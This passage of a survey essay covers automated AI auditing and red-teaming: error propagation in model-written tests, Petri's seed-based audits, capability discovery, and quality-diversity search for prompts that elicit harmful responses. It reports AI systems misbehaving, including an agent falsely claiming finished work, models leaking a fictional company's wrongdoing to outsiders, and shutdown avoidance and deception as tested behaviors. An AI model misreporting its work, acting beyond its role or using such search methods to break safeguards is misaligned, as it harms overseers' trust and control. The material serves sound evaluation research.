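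*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that, in a related task, repeated readings brought diminishing returns but no plateau. A model looked for defects in code written by another company's model, and hidden tests determined which programs were defective. Eight independent readings together caught 30.0 percent of the defective programs, with the eighth adding 1.93 percentage points. They also flagged 16.0 percent of the correct programs, so some of the added catches may have been lucky guesses. A plateau could still appear after more than eight readings.

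### Tests written after the code

A generator can also acquire a gap from what it is testing. Developers often have a model write a program and then ask for tests in the same conversation. If the program is wrong, the model may treat the program's behavior as correct and write tests that confirm it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) calls this error propagation.

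The researchers collected faulty programs by having models attempt tasks from three standard benchmarks ten times each. They discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then for each task kept the program that failed the fewest. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed it.

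Models that saw only the task description detected about 25 percent of the faults, while models that had the faulty program in their conversation detected about 14 percent. In a fresh conversation, adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 points, and all five models did worse. Once the models had the code, removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points.

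Asking the models to reason more carefully did not fix the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues had them summarize the code first, reason step by step, or check their tests with a series of questions. When the models could see the code, the tests from all three approaches detected 13 to 16 points fewer faults, on average, than tests from a plain request with only the description. The checking questions led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write nearly twice as many tests, but those tests still detected fewer faults. The tests also did not run less of the code, since nearly all sets covered more than 90 percent of its lines.

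The expected outputs are the more likely cause. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behavior less frequently than tests by models that saw the code, but detected it more frequently. Those models wrote inputs that triggered the fault, but apparently gave the wrong answer as the expected output. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected outputs directly, so this is an inference.

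An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that models wrote worse tests when shown incorrect code. It gave 11 older models a task description with either correct or incorrect code. With correct code, 73.9 percent of the models' tests were valid, compared with 47.1 percent with incorrect code. The share of bugs detected fell from 47.4 to 38.1 percent. Of the invalid tests GPT-4 wrote after seeing a description and incorrect code, 97.9 percent were invalid because the expected output was wrong.

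The description protected the models better in this study. When the tests had to catch the faulty program the model had seen, the average detection rate was 69 percent with the description alone, 63 percent with the description and the faulty code, and 42 percent with the faulty code alone. The studies may differ because Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, while Konstantinou and colleagues picked the hardest to detect, and a subtle fault may be easier to mistake for intended behavior.

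Huang and colleagues found that replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered the share of valid tests by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model writing the tests had also written the code. If models simply trusted their own work, their own faulty code should have lowered the share more. The results varied widely, and some models wrote more valid tests with incorrect code, so the exact difference means little. But the finding does suggest that error propagation comes largely from having the faulty code in view, whoever wrote it.

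This also limits what the 2026 study can show about shared blind spots. The same model wrote the tests with and without the code, so the drop from 25 to 14 percent measures the effect of seeing the code. Hiding the code removes that effect but leaves any misconception the model already had. The 75 percent of faults the models missed without the code may include some they missed because of such misconceptions, along with others that are hard to find.

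### A second pair of eyes

If a model has the same gaps when checking work as when producing it, a different model should find problems the first one misses. Reviewing the evidence afresh may help even if the model is the same. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) uses one AI agent to install and configure software for testing other agents, and a separate agent to audit the result. Both run on Claude Opus.

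The first agent often reports that it has finished when it has used placeholder data or left the software on the wrong screen. The auditing agent therefore checks screenshots and logs instead of relying on the first agent's report. This can expose a false report, but if both agents make the same mistake about how the software should be set up, the audit might approve it.

It is harder to tell whether a different model makes a better auditor. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a stronger auditor from the same company as the code-writing model had a catch rate for defective programs 26.4 points lower than that of an auditor from another company. But it also flagged only 3.3 percent of the correct programs, compared with 16.0 percent for the other auditor, and the two used different sampling. Under a looser rule for what counted as a finding, the same-company auditor did better.

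*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three models check solutions to science problems for invalid shortcuts. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3 percent of its own solutions and 41.9 percent of the other models'. The difference could reflect leniency toward itself, or its solutions may have contained fewer shortcuts. The other two auditors flagged only 21.6 percent of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 was harsher on its own work than they were. To measure leniency, researchers need a way to identify faulty solutions that doesn't rely on an auditor's opinion.

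### Probes without a reference solution

Some probes of a language model's behavior resemble program tests in that the correct answer can be computed. For example, a tester can have a model write questions about converting Ethiopian dates and have a calendar program supply the answers. This keeps the models' shared errors out of the answer key, though the model writing the questions may still omit the calendar's thirteenth month.

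No program can compute the right response when a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, so the judge takes the place of the reference solution. The judge may overlook the same flattery that the target produces. The detection rates from programming don't carry over here, because nobody has a complete set of wrong responses to count. The specification is also less precise than in a programming contest, because reasonable people can disagree about when politeness becomes flattery.

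The effect of seeing faulty code may well carry over to judging behavior. A judge that reads a target's confident explanation before deciding what a good answer would contain could adopt the target's mistake, as the models did when they wrote tests after seeing the faulty code. A tester can guard against this by having the generator write the scoring criteria along with the probe, before the target responds. The evidence for this precaution comes from code, so testers would be wise to try it on behavior before relying on it.

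User complaints and past incidents are roughly equivalent to records of human mistakes. They could give a generator examples of real failures, as SAGA's corrected submissions do. Researchers can also plant a behavior in the target, so that they know the right answer when they test for it.

Another substitute is disagreement between models. *Differences That Matter* (2025) describes an auditor that writes questions about images, aiming for ones that a target model answers differently from a group of other models. Of 1,000 such questions, 81.3 percent exposed a real weakness in the target. The method works because a target is rarely right when every other model is wrong. But it can only find failures that the other models don't share. If the target and the other models all say the Ethiopian year has twelve months instead of thirteen, the method discards the question.

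## How far automated discovery repeats what people expect

People's expectations can shape a search for unexpected failures when people choose the behaviors to look for, outline the scenarios, or write the categories that the judge scores. Even when a model makes all of these choices, it may choose much as a person would have, because it learned from human writing which tasks seem worth trying.

### People name the behavior and a model writes the questions

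In an early system, described in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues chose the behaviors to test, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, and had a language model write questions about each one. This produced 154 sets of questions, many of them simple yes-or-no questions. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels, which mark the answer that would show the behavior.

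This is good evidence that a model can write usable questions about a behavior somebody has named, but it is not evidence that the questions are diverse, since 1,000 versions of one question could all be relevant and correctly labeled.

Even when people chose what to test, the results could surprise them. Perez, Ringer and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer back. Someone had to think of flattery before the model could write questions about it, but the tests could show that flattery increased with model size without anyone predicting it.

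### Scenarios that grow from a seed

Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated conversations, leaves more to the model. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a few sentences long. The probe generator, which Anthropic calls the auditor, generates the details and carries on the conversation. One seed has the auditor play a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through an IV drip. Another has it pose as a partner in a wealth-management firm whose files show that the AI will soon receive instructions to favor risky investments.

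The first release, in October 2025, came with 111 seeds and 36 scoring dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation. Anthropic tried it on 14 target models, using five models as both auditors and judges. Each target had 555 conversations (111 × 5), and each conversation received five sets of scores. Using five auditors makes the results depend less on any one model, but all five worked from the same 111 seeds. If no seed leads toward a particular failure, changing the auditor probably won't do much to reveal it.

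One seed comes close to open-ended discovery. The auditor must communicate only with up and down arrows and try to get the target to misbehave, but a person came up with the idea of using arrows.

Anthropic says, based on experience rather than measurement, that models from 2025 are weak at inventing high-level strategies and realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at turning one seed into a set of similar ones. Early versions of the auditor predictably asked leading questions, set up obviously artificial situations, and either gave up after one refusal or badgered the target. The developers improved the auditor by reading transcripts and rewriting its instructions. This works for faults visible in the transcripts, but there are no transcripts of scenarios the auditor never tried.

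Anthropic also based the scoring dimensions on behaviors that had come up in its research. One of them, "misaligned behavior", is a deliberate catch-all for anything that might be concerning. Judges sometimes gave transcripts a high score on this dimension even when its written definition excluded what had happened. The developers therefore added looser categories, such as "disappointing behavior", and had the impression that this made the main scores more accurate. A catch-all lets the judge record a failure that no other dimension covers, but a person still has to read the transcript to find out what the failure was.

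Petri has helped to produce at least one odd result. Some models, when told to act independently inside a fictional company, tried to report the company's wrongdoing to outsiders, which Anthropic had already seen in earlier audits. Its researchers read the new transcripts, thought of four factors that might influence the behavior, and tested each one. To check whether the models were just playing their part in a story, they wrote scenarios in which the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The models sometimes reported that too, though less often. Petri ran the conversations, but people noticed the pattern and designed the test that produced the odd result.

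### Later versions of Petri

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new ones cover situations such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. The release also recommends a mostly human process for writing seeds, in which researchers collect ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, then drop drafts that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative. Anthropic suggests sometimes trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to check that a seed can elicit anything at all, but it favors failures that older models have, so a seed for a failure that first appears in newer models might look useless.

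Anthropic then handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI, hoping that outsiders would see Petri's results as more neutral. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the move on May 8, together with the release of version 3.0, which lets users modify the auditor and the target separately. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. An audit still begins with seeds, which users can choose from the built-in set or write themselves.

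Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a companion tool that takes a description of a behavior, such as sycophancy, and generates both the seeds and the scoring dimensions. The user still has to think of the behavior, though no longer the scenario. Using one description for both the scenarios and the scoring also creates a new risk. If the description leaves out some form of flattery, such as praising a user's work by criticizing a rival's, the scenarios may not elicit that form and the judge may not count it.

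### Evolving the seeds

AlphaPetri, a proposed system from outside Anthropic, replaces human-written seeds with an evolutionary search. Models write seeds, a Petri-style audit scores them, and the program builds new seeds from the most successful ones. In a small pilot on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 4 of 15 evolved seeds produced a high deception score, compared with 5 of 15 seeds from Petri's human-written library.

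The developers call this parity, but 15 seeds are far too few to establish it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 55 percent for the evolved seeds and from about 12 to 62 percent for the human ones. The comparison may also favor the evolved seeds, because all 15 targeted deception, while many seeds in Petri's library target something else.

Even a firm tie would show only that the evolved seeds succeed as often, not that they reveal anything new. Three of the four seeds the developers published in full are set in financial companies, and some are fairly direct requests for a misleading document. The search gives extra credit for eliciting rare behaviors, but its list of behaviors comes from Petri's scoring dimensions. It can credit a kind of failure that isn't on the list only if the seed happens to look unusual.

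In the pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often declined to write adversarial seeds, so the developers used other models. Refusing to write a certain kind of probe leaves the same gap in the tests as failing to come up with it.

### A filter for what is interesting

Automated Capability Discovery, the system that Lu, Hu and Clune used to probe GPT-4o, works without a human-written list of behaviors, and its only human seeds are a few trivial tasks. People still set the format. Every task has to be plain text, fit into a single exchange, and come with code that returns pass or fail. The single-exchange limit excludes failures that develop over a long conversation.

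Lu and colleagues also wrote the instructions, which tell the generator to propose something that could reveal surprising abilities or failures and allow it up to five revisions. The filter is GPT-4o, which decides whether a task is "interestingly new" compared with its five nearest neighbors in the archive. Its instructions mention the subject, the difficulty, the ability being measured and whether the target succeeded. To pass a task, the target must succeed in three of its five attempts.

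The idea of letting a model judge what is interesting comes from research on agents that learn to play games. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent to keep learning new skills indefinitely. A common approach trains the agent on whatever it is currently getting better at, but the agent can then spend forever on trivial variations, such as arranging silverware in slightly different ways. So they asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, reasoning that a model trained on human writing has already learned people's sense of what is worth doing.

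One of their experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The boring tasks repeated interesting ones with different numbers, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. GPT-3 sorted the tasks after being shown a few examples of how to choose. If it labeled a task boring, the training program cut that task's weight to a thousandth. The agent typically learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 when it trained on whatever it was improving at and 3 when it trained on random tasks.

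GPT-3's choices worked nearly as well as a perfect list would have. But the researchers defined that list themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can reproduce their judgment of what is interesting. A training program needs that ability, but it could be a handicap in a search for failures that nobody expects. For example, "Was 1900 a leap year?" and "Was 2000 a leap year?" differ only in a number, and a filter that removes such changes as uninteresting may discard the one question that exposes a target model's mistake.

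Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimizes for its ratings. If developers trained a generator to produce tasks that pass the filter, for example, passing might no longer say much about whether a task is interesting. Automated Capability Discovery uses the filter only to select tasks, not to train the generator, so it puts less optimization pressure on the filter. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues suggest correcting the filter with more human feedback, which would bring it closer still to what people already find interesting.

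*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) moved the judgment later in the process. The archive had grown too large for the generator to read, so a model compared each finished task with its nearest neighbors in the archive. Automated Capability Discovery does the same.

### Interesting to whom

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from mathematics on how well such a filter matches human taste. It compared ratings from 12 language models with those of 63 people with some college mathematics, who rated how interesting contest problems were on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' average ratings followed the human averages fairly well, accounting for 48 to 78 percent of the variation between problems, depending on the model. For comparison, the ratings from one half of the human group accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the other half's.

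The models did much worse at reproducing the range of opinion. Mishra and colleagues calculated how far a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the full set of human ratings for a problem. The distance was between 12 and 22 points for each model and 21 for GPT-5, compared with 9.5 points between two halves of the human group. Unlike people, models that reason before answering also treated interest and difficulty as almost the same thing.

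The study had only 18 problems and did not include GPT-4o, the model that served as the filter in Automated Capability Discovery. Still, it suggests that a filter that follows average taste could reject tasks that interest only a few people, such as one about an obscure calendar that might fascinate one specialist in fifty and bore everyone else. Combining models may help, since the best small groups matched the human ratings about as closely as the two halves of the human group matched each other. However, adding more models usually made the match worse.

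### Whose portrait the tasks paint

Lu and colleagues ran their system for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models. A clustering program then sorted the accepted tasks into groups.

| Generator | Target | Accepted tasks | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

In the first run, the filter was still accepting about 20 percent of proposals at the end, compared with 27 percent over the whole run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had not yet exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. They may be right, but the acceptance rate also depends on how strict the filter is. A filter that compares each proposal with only five neighbors, with no fixed standard for novelty, could keep accepting small variations for a long time.

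The similar collections that Lu and colleagues call a "capability signature" came from three shorter runs of 500 rounds each, with GPT-4o as both generator and target. The target has some influence on the collection, because the generator adjusts the difficulty to the target's results and the filter may take the target's success into account. But these runs can't separate that influence from the generator's tendencies.

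When only the target model was changed, the number of accepted tasks and their broad subjects stayed about the same. The number more than doubled with a new generator. The cluster names clearly reflect Claude's tendencies. Of the 46 names, 24 mention AI and 9 mention quantum ideas (for example, "Quantum-inspired music composition and cognitive modeling"). Those 9 clusters contain 633 tasks, more than a fifth of the total. This focus probably doesn't reflect GPT-4o, whose own tasks were about things like recipes, jokes and contracts.

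Claude probably added less than the extra clusters suggest. The clustering program needed at least 16 tasks to form a cluster, so a larger collection will tend to have more clusters. GPT-4o, the filter in every run, accepted 57 percent of Claude's proposals, perhaps because they really were more varied or because their elaborate vocabulary made similar tasks look different. Having people judge which tasks test the same thing, using random samples of equal size from each collection, would help to settle this.

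The generator seems to determine most of the subjects, but the success rates depend more on the target. GPT-4o succeeded at 70 percent of the puzzles in its own collection, while Llama3-8B succeeded at only 28 percent of the puzzles written for it. A developer can learn something from a low score, but can't tell how the target would handle a subject the generator left out.

Some of GPT-4o's perfect scores may mean only that a judge based on the same model missed its mistakes. GPT-4o succeeded at all 168 tasks in four clusters, covering legal texts, emotional conversations, metaphors and recipes. Code can't easily check such tasks, so the system uses a judge based on GPT-4o. In the human survey, people judged far fewer answers correct on tasks they considered difficult, but the automatic success rate barely changed with difficulty.

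### New tests from familiar ideas

A defender of automated discovery could reply that a new test can combine familiar concepts in a way nobody has thought of. Two hundred concepts make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, and people have tried very few of them. Some failures depend on such combinations. GPT-4o could probably have replaced "dog" with "cat" on request, but it failed to after reversing and capitalizing the sentence.

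This reply is right about how many tests are possible, but a generator doesn't choose evenly among them, and Lu and colleagues tell theirs not to combine too many concepts in one task. Combining concepts also can't supply a missing one. Suppose a generator has 200 concepts and lacks a 201st, the thirteen-month year. It could still produce about 98.5 percent of all possible groups of three, but none that could expose the fault in the target's Ethiopian dates.

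A new test may also turn up an old failure. Claude asked GPT-4o to make a cipher out of a list of color words, and GPT-4o used the names of animals instead. The task is unusual, but ignoring part of an instruction is one of the best-known faults of language models. (The task was itself faulty, since the list had only ten colors for 26 letters and nobody could have decoded the message.)

A question that any schoolteacher could have written can also reveal a surprising failure. Another task told GPT-4o to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. This is surprising because the same model solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues.

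### What would count as a surprise

Lu and colleagues tried to find the surprising results automatically. They first asked crowdworkers to mark the tasks that surprised them, but the crowdworkers marked about 37 percent, which was too many to be useful. They then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but its choices often differed from the researchers' own. In the end, the researchers picked the examples by hand. So although a model wrote and filtered the tasks, people chose which discoveries to present, and they chose ones they could recognize as surprising.

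It also matters whose expectations a result contradicts. When Llama3-8B got stuck repeating itself on a logic puzzle, Lu and colleagues counted this as a genuine discovery for GPT-4o, whose training data ended before that version of Llama came out. But they acknowledge that small models were already known for this fault. GPT-4o's training data could have described the fault many times without mentioning Llama3-8B.

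A better test would record people's expectations first. Researchers could show experienced users several thousand generated tasks, without the target's answers, and ask them to estimate how likely the target is to fail each one. A single unexpected failure would mean little, because even if the estimates were accurate, the target would fail about 20 of every 1,000 tasks rated at 2 percent. But if it failed 30 of 50 related tasks that users had rated at 2 percent, and kept failing after researchers reworded them, the users would clearly have missed something. The correct answers would have to come from a source other than the generator and the judge, such as a calendar program.

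Asking experts to predict which tasks the target will fail would still miss some discoveries, because reading a task can make the failure easy to predict. An expert who reads a question about the Ethiopian calendar may correctly predict that the target will get it wrong, yet never have thought of asking it. To count such cases, researchers would need a group of people to write their own tests first, given the same request as the generator and plenty of time. The researchers could then look for failures that the generated probes expose but none of the human tests do.

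## Search that rewards difference

When testers tell a generator to be original, or filter its output for interesting tasks, they rely on a model to judge what is new. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by repeatedly altering and selecting them, instead build a preference for difference into the search rules. They developed these methods for problems such as designing robots, and testers have since adapted them to write probes.

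### Novelty search

An ordinary search keeps the solutions that score best and alters them to look for better ones. It gets stuck when the route to the best solution leads through worse ones. Suppose a target gets 10 percent of questions about the lengths of months wrong, 2 percent of general questions about other calendars, and 90 percent of questions about the thirteenth month of the Ethiopian calendar. A search that starts with the lengths of months and only accepts higher failure rates will never move on to general questions about other calendars, so it is unlikely to reach the thirteenth month.

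Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the score and selects only for difference. The user defines a distance between behaviors, and the novelty of a solution *x* is usually its average distance from the *k* most similar solutions found so far:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

The program keeps and alters the most novel solutions and stops when one of them happens to solve the problem. It also stores earlier solutions in an archive, because otherwise the search can return to places it has already searched. In the example, the program would keep questions about other calendars because they differ from the earlier ones, even though the target answers nearly all of them correctly.

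In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) report that novelty search can beat score-driven search on problems like this, but works badly when the space of possible behaviors is very large. The space of possible texts is extremely large. If changing a place name increases the measured distance between two questions, a generator could set the same question in a thousand villages and keep being scored as novel.

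Lehman and Stanley also proposed a version that rewards performance but compares each solution only with its 15 nearest neighbors, so a good solution of a weak kind isn't compared with every solution of a strong kind.

### One winner in each cell

Mouret and Clune's own method, MAP-Elites, is a simpler way to get both quality and variety. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few descriptors, which are the features along which the solutions should vary. For robots, quality might be speed, and the descriptors might be height and weight. The user then divides each descriptor into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. The program generates some random solutions, puts each one in its cell, and repeats four steps:

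1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Make a copy and mutate it, which means changing it slightly.
3. Measure the quality and descriptors of the new solution. The descriptors determine its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there. Otherwise, discard it.

Each solution competes only within its own cell, so a slow, heavy robot stays in the archive as long as it is the fastest of its size.

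Two numbers usually summarize the result. Archive coverage is the share of cells that contain a solution. The QD (quality-diversity) score is the total quality of all stored solutions. Mouret and Clune measure coverage only over cells that can be filled, since the laws of physics may rule out some robots. Nobody knows which cells probes can fill, so studies of language models generally divide by the total number of cells.

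Suppose a tester sorts questions about dates by calendar (Gregorian, Islamic or Persian) and by task (counting days or naming the weekday), which gives six cells. Quality is the share of attempts in which the target answers wrongly. The first six steps might go like this:

| Step | Altered from | New question | Failure rate | Result | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Gregorian, counting days | 0.1 | Stored | 17% | 0.1 |
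| 2 | Step 1 | Islamic, counting days | 0.4 | Stored | 33% | 0.5 |
| 3 | Step 2 | Islamic, counting days | 0.3 | Discarded | 33% | 0.5 |
| 4 | Step 2 | Islamic, weekday | 0.7 | Stored | 50% | 1.2 |
| 5 | Step 4 | Gregorian, weekday | 0.2 | Stored | 67% | 1.4 |
| 6 | Step 5 | Gregorian, counting days | 0.9 | Replaces step 1 | 67% | 2.2 |

The question in step 6 might involve February 1900. It belongs in the same cell as the first question, but the search reached it through two Islamic questions and a weekday question. Such detours are a major reason to use the method. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some of their best solutions and found that it often passed through many distant parts of the grid.

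In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each network's place in the grid depended on its connection cost and modularity. MAP-Elites filled more cells than ordinary evolutionary search, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling. It also found better individual networks than the ordinary search, which aimed only to find the best one. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft and warned that the numbers might change.

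### Language models as mutator and judge

Random changes work on a list of robot dimensions but turn a question into nonsense. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses one language model, the mutator, to rewrite stored prompts and another, the judge, to decide which to keep.

Samvelyan and colleagues also changed the order of the steps. Their program first picks a stored prompt and the cell that the new prompt should belong to, then has the mutator rewrite the stored prompt for that cell. The target responds to the new prompt, and the judge compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell. The judge does this several times, with the two responses in different orders, and the majority decides. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores partly because no later prompt can beat one that already has the maximum score.

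Choosing the cell first counters mode collapse. Samvelyan and colleagues note that the mutator could otherwise miss entire categories. The program also picks cells with weak prompts more often, so more of the search goes toward improving them.

Most of their experiments looked for harmful responses, but one looked for trivia questions that the target, Llama 2-chat 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, gets wrong. Its archive sorted questions by topic, length and question word, such as "who" or "when". The judge compared the target's answers with those of the 70-billion-parameter version, which stood in for the correct ones.

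Rainbow Teaming filled 97 percent of the cells. A simpler method that wrote every question from scratch filled 90 percent, with gaps mainly among short questions. The average quality of the questions was 0.91 for Rainbow Teaming and 0.79 for the simpler method. Rainbow Teaming's questions also overlapped less in wording (a Self-BLEU of 0.50, compared with 0.60). So reusing earlier questions helped, but most of the coverage didn't depend on it.

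These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they needed careful reading even at the time. A cell counts as filled even if the target answers its question correctly. A larger model from the same family served as a proxy for the truth, so a misconception both models shared would have been hard to detect.

A full archive can also be repetitive. The program normally rejects a new prompt that shares too much wording with the one it came from. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched this filter off in the experiments on harmful responses, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, while Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found a few very effective prompts and reused them, with small changes, in many cells.

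Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions from different cells tend to have a lot in common. An engineer can use this to speed up the search, but for a tester it means that 100 full cells may expose far fewer than 100 faults.

### Fuller cells and fuller grids

MAP-Elites keeps one solution per cell, which can throw away useful probes. If two questions about Gregorian dates fall in the same cell, and one exposes the leap-year fault while the other exposes a mistake in counting the first day of an interval, MAP-Elites keeps only the one with the higher failure rate. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) avoids this by keeping every prompt that scores above a threshold. It also scores prompts separately instead of comparing them in pairs, so it can evaluate a whole batch at once.

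Against one target, RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 different prompts, while Rainbow Teaming stored 100. Dang and colleagues report that the two methods had similar diversity scores, around 0.84 (1 minus Self-BLEU, counting single words). But they scored a version of RainbowPlus limited to one prompt per cell, because Self-BLEU takes too long to compute on large sets. The score therefore doesn't show how varied the 10,400 prompts were. The categories were of the same kind as before, so the extra prompts could add variety within cells but not create new ones.

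Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train the generator itself to fill a grid. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of request. In each training step, they pick a cell and tell the generator to write a prompt for it. The reward multiplies three numbers:

reward = P(harm matches the cell) · P(style matches the cell) · (harmfulness of the response)

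Judge models supply all three. A prompt that works well but belongs in another cell gets little reward, so the generator can't do well by repeating one success. Wang and colleagues train four generators, each responsible for some of the styles, and regularly reassign each style to the generator that produces it most.

They compared their method with others by sorting all the prompts into the same grid. The table shows coverage for three targets.

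| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example prompts | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same, with the cell named in the request | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Reward for harmful responses only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The generator trained only on success started from the model in the first row. Its QD score rose, but its coverage fell on all three targets. This is mode collapse again, measured here in categories of behavior instead of words. Naming the cell during imitation added 9 to 15 points without any reinforcement learning.

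Rainbow Teaming's low coverage here is surprising, because it can tell the mutator to write for each cell. One likely reason is that Rainbow Teaming files each prompt under the categories the mutator was told to write for, while Wang and colleagues had judges decide which categories each prompt actually fit. The starting prompts and the models also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Still, a tester who reports coverage should check at least a sample of the labels.

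The top score is less impressive than it looks, because Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming was the only one of these methods rewarded for filling the grid's 154 cells. To check that it hadn't just learned the quirks of one judge, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles of the finished prompts. The QD score against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 102.2 to 96.2, still well above the scores of the other reward-trained generators. This is a useful check on the labels, but the new judge chose from the same 11 styles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other categories could change the scores and leave a systematic study of this to future work.

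High coverage isn't always possible. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolves short descriptions of a strategy, which a program turns into text using templates. The search filled 36 of the archive's 216 cells (six strategies × six text formats × six length ranges), and coverage stopped rising after about 20 of the 30 generations.

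Mitra interprets the plateau as a sign that the search had run long enough. But the number of filled cells, 36, is also the number of combinations of strategy and format. If the templates made all prompts with the same combination about equally long, each combination could reach only one of its six cells, and coverage could not exceed 16.7 percent. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty because nothing belongs in it or because the search failed to find what does. The coverage figure alone doesn't show which explanation applies here.

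### Putting difference into the reward

Some methods reward difference without dividing anything into cells. In curiosity-driven generation, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, the generator earns extra reward for prompts that are unlike its earlier ones. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method measures likeness by overlap in wording and by the similarity of embeddings. In simplified form,

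reward = (failure score) − *w* · (average similarity to earlier prompts)

where *w* is the weight given to novelty. Suppose a question about an interval gets a failure score of 0.9 and has an average similarity of 0.8 to the earlier prompts, while a question about the Ethiopian calendar gets 0.5 and has a similarity of 0.2. If *w* is 1, the Ethiopian question earns more (0.3 against 0.1). If *w* is 0.5, the interval question does (0.5 against 0.4).

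This reward changes during training. As the generator writes more questions about intervals, they become more similar to earlier prompts and earn less reward. The generator therefore can't settle permanently on one successful kind of question, the way Perez and colleagues' generator settled on "invisible".

Wang and colleagues object that prompts may differ in wording or embedding without differing in approach, and that earlier methods of this kind increased diversity but lowered success rates. Their experiments include a related method rather than curiosity rewards themselves. This method trains a generator to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, and they chose it because earlier work had found it to be more diverse than curiosity-driven generation. It reached 74 to 80 percent of the cells without using the grid in its reward.

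In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) start with a response *y*, such as a particular false statement. Their generator, called an investigator, has to write a prompt *x* that makes the target produce *y*.

The investigator first trains on a large number of ordinary prompts and the target's responses to them, learning to predict the prompt from the response. After this stage, its prompts are on the right subject but often fail to produce the exact response. In the next stage, it writes several prompts for each response, and training favors the ones that make the target more likely to give that response.

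This second stage narrows the output. Some investigators mostly learned to tell the target to repeat the text after them, which produces the text but reveals very little about the target.

Li and colleagues therefore train a series of investigators, each with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would write. In round *i*, the reward is

log *p*_target(*y* | *x*) − λ · log *p*_earlier(*x* | *y*)

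where *p*_target is the probability that the target gives the response, *p*_earlier is the probability that the mixture of earlier investigators writes the prompt, and λ is the strength of the penalty. After each round, the new investigator joins the mixture. This is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method that solves a hard optimization problem through a series of easier ones.

Suppose that λ is 0.5, as in one of their experiments. A "repeat after me" prompt makes the target produce the text 80 percent of the time, and the earlier investigators write that prompt 90 percent of the time. The prompt's reward is ln 0.8 − 0.5 · ln 0.9, or about −0.17. Another prompt gets the text only 30 percent of the time, but the earlier investigators write that prompt 1 percent of the time. Its reward is ln 0.3 − 0.5 · ln 0.01, or about 1.10, so the next round will favor it.

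When the investigators had to elicit passages of ordinary web text, the entropy of their prompts (a measure of variety) fell from 0.90 to 0.40 in the first round. It rose to 2.58 in the second, although those prompts worked less well on average. The mixture of four rounds had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts worked better than the first round's best, which suggests that different responses needed different kinds of prompt.

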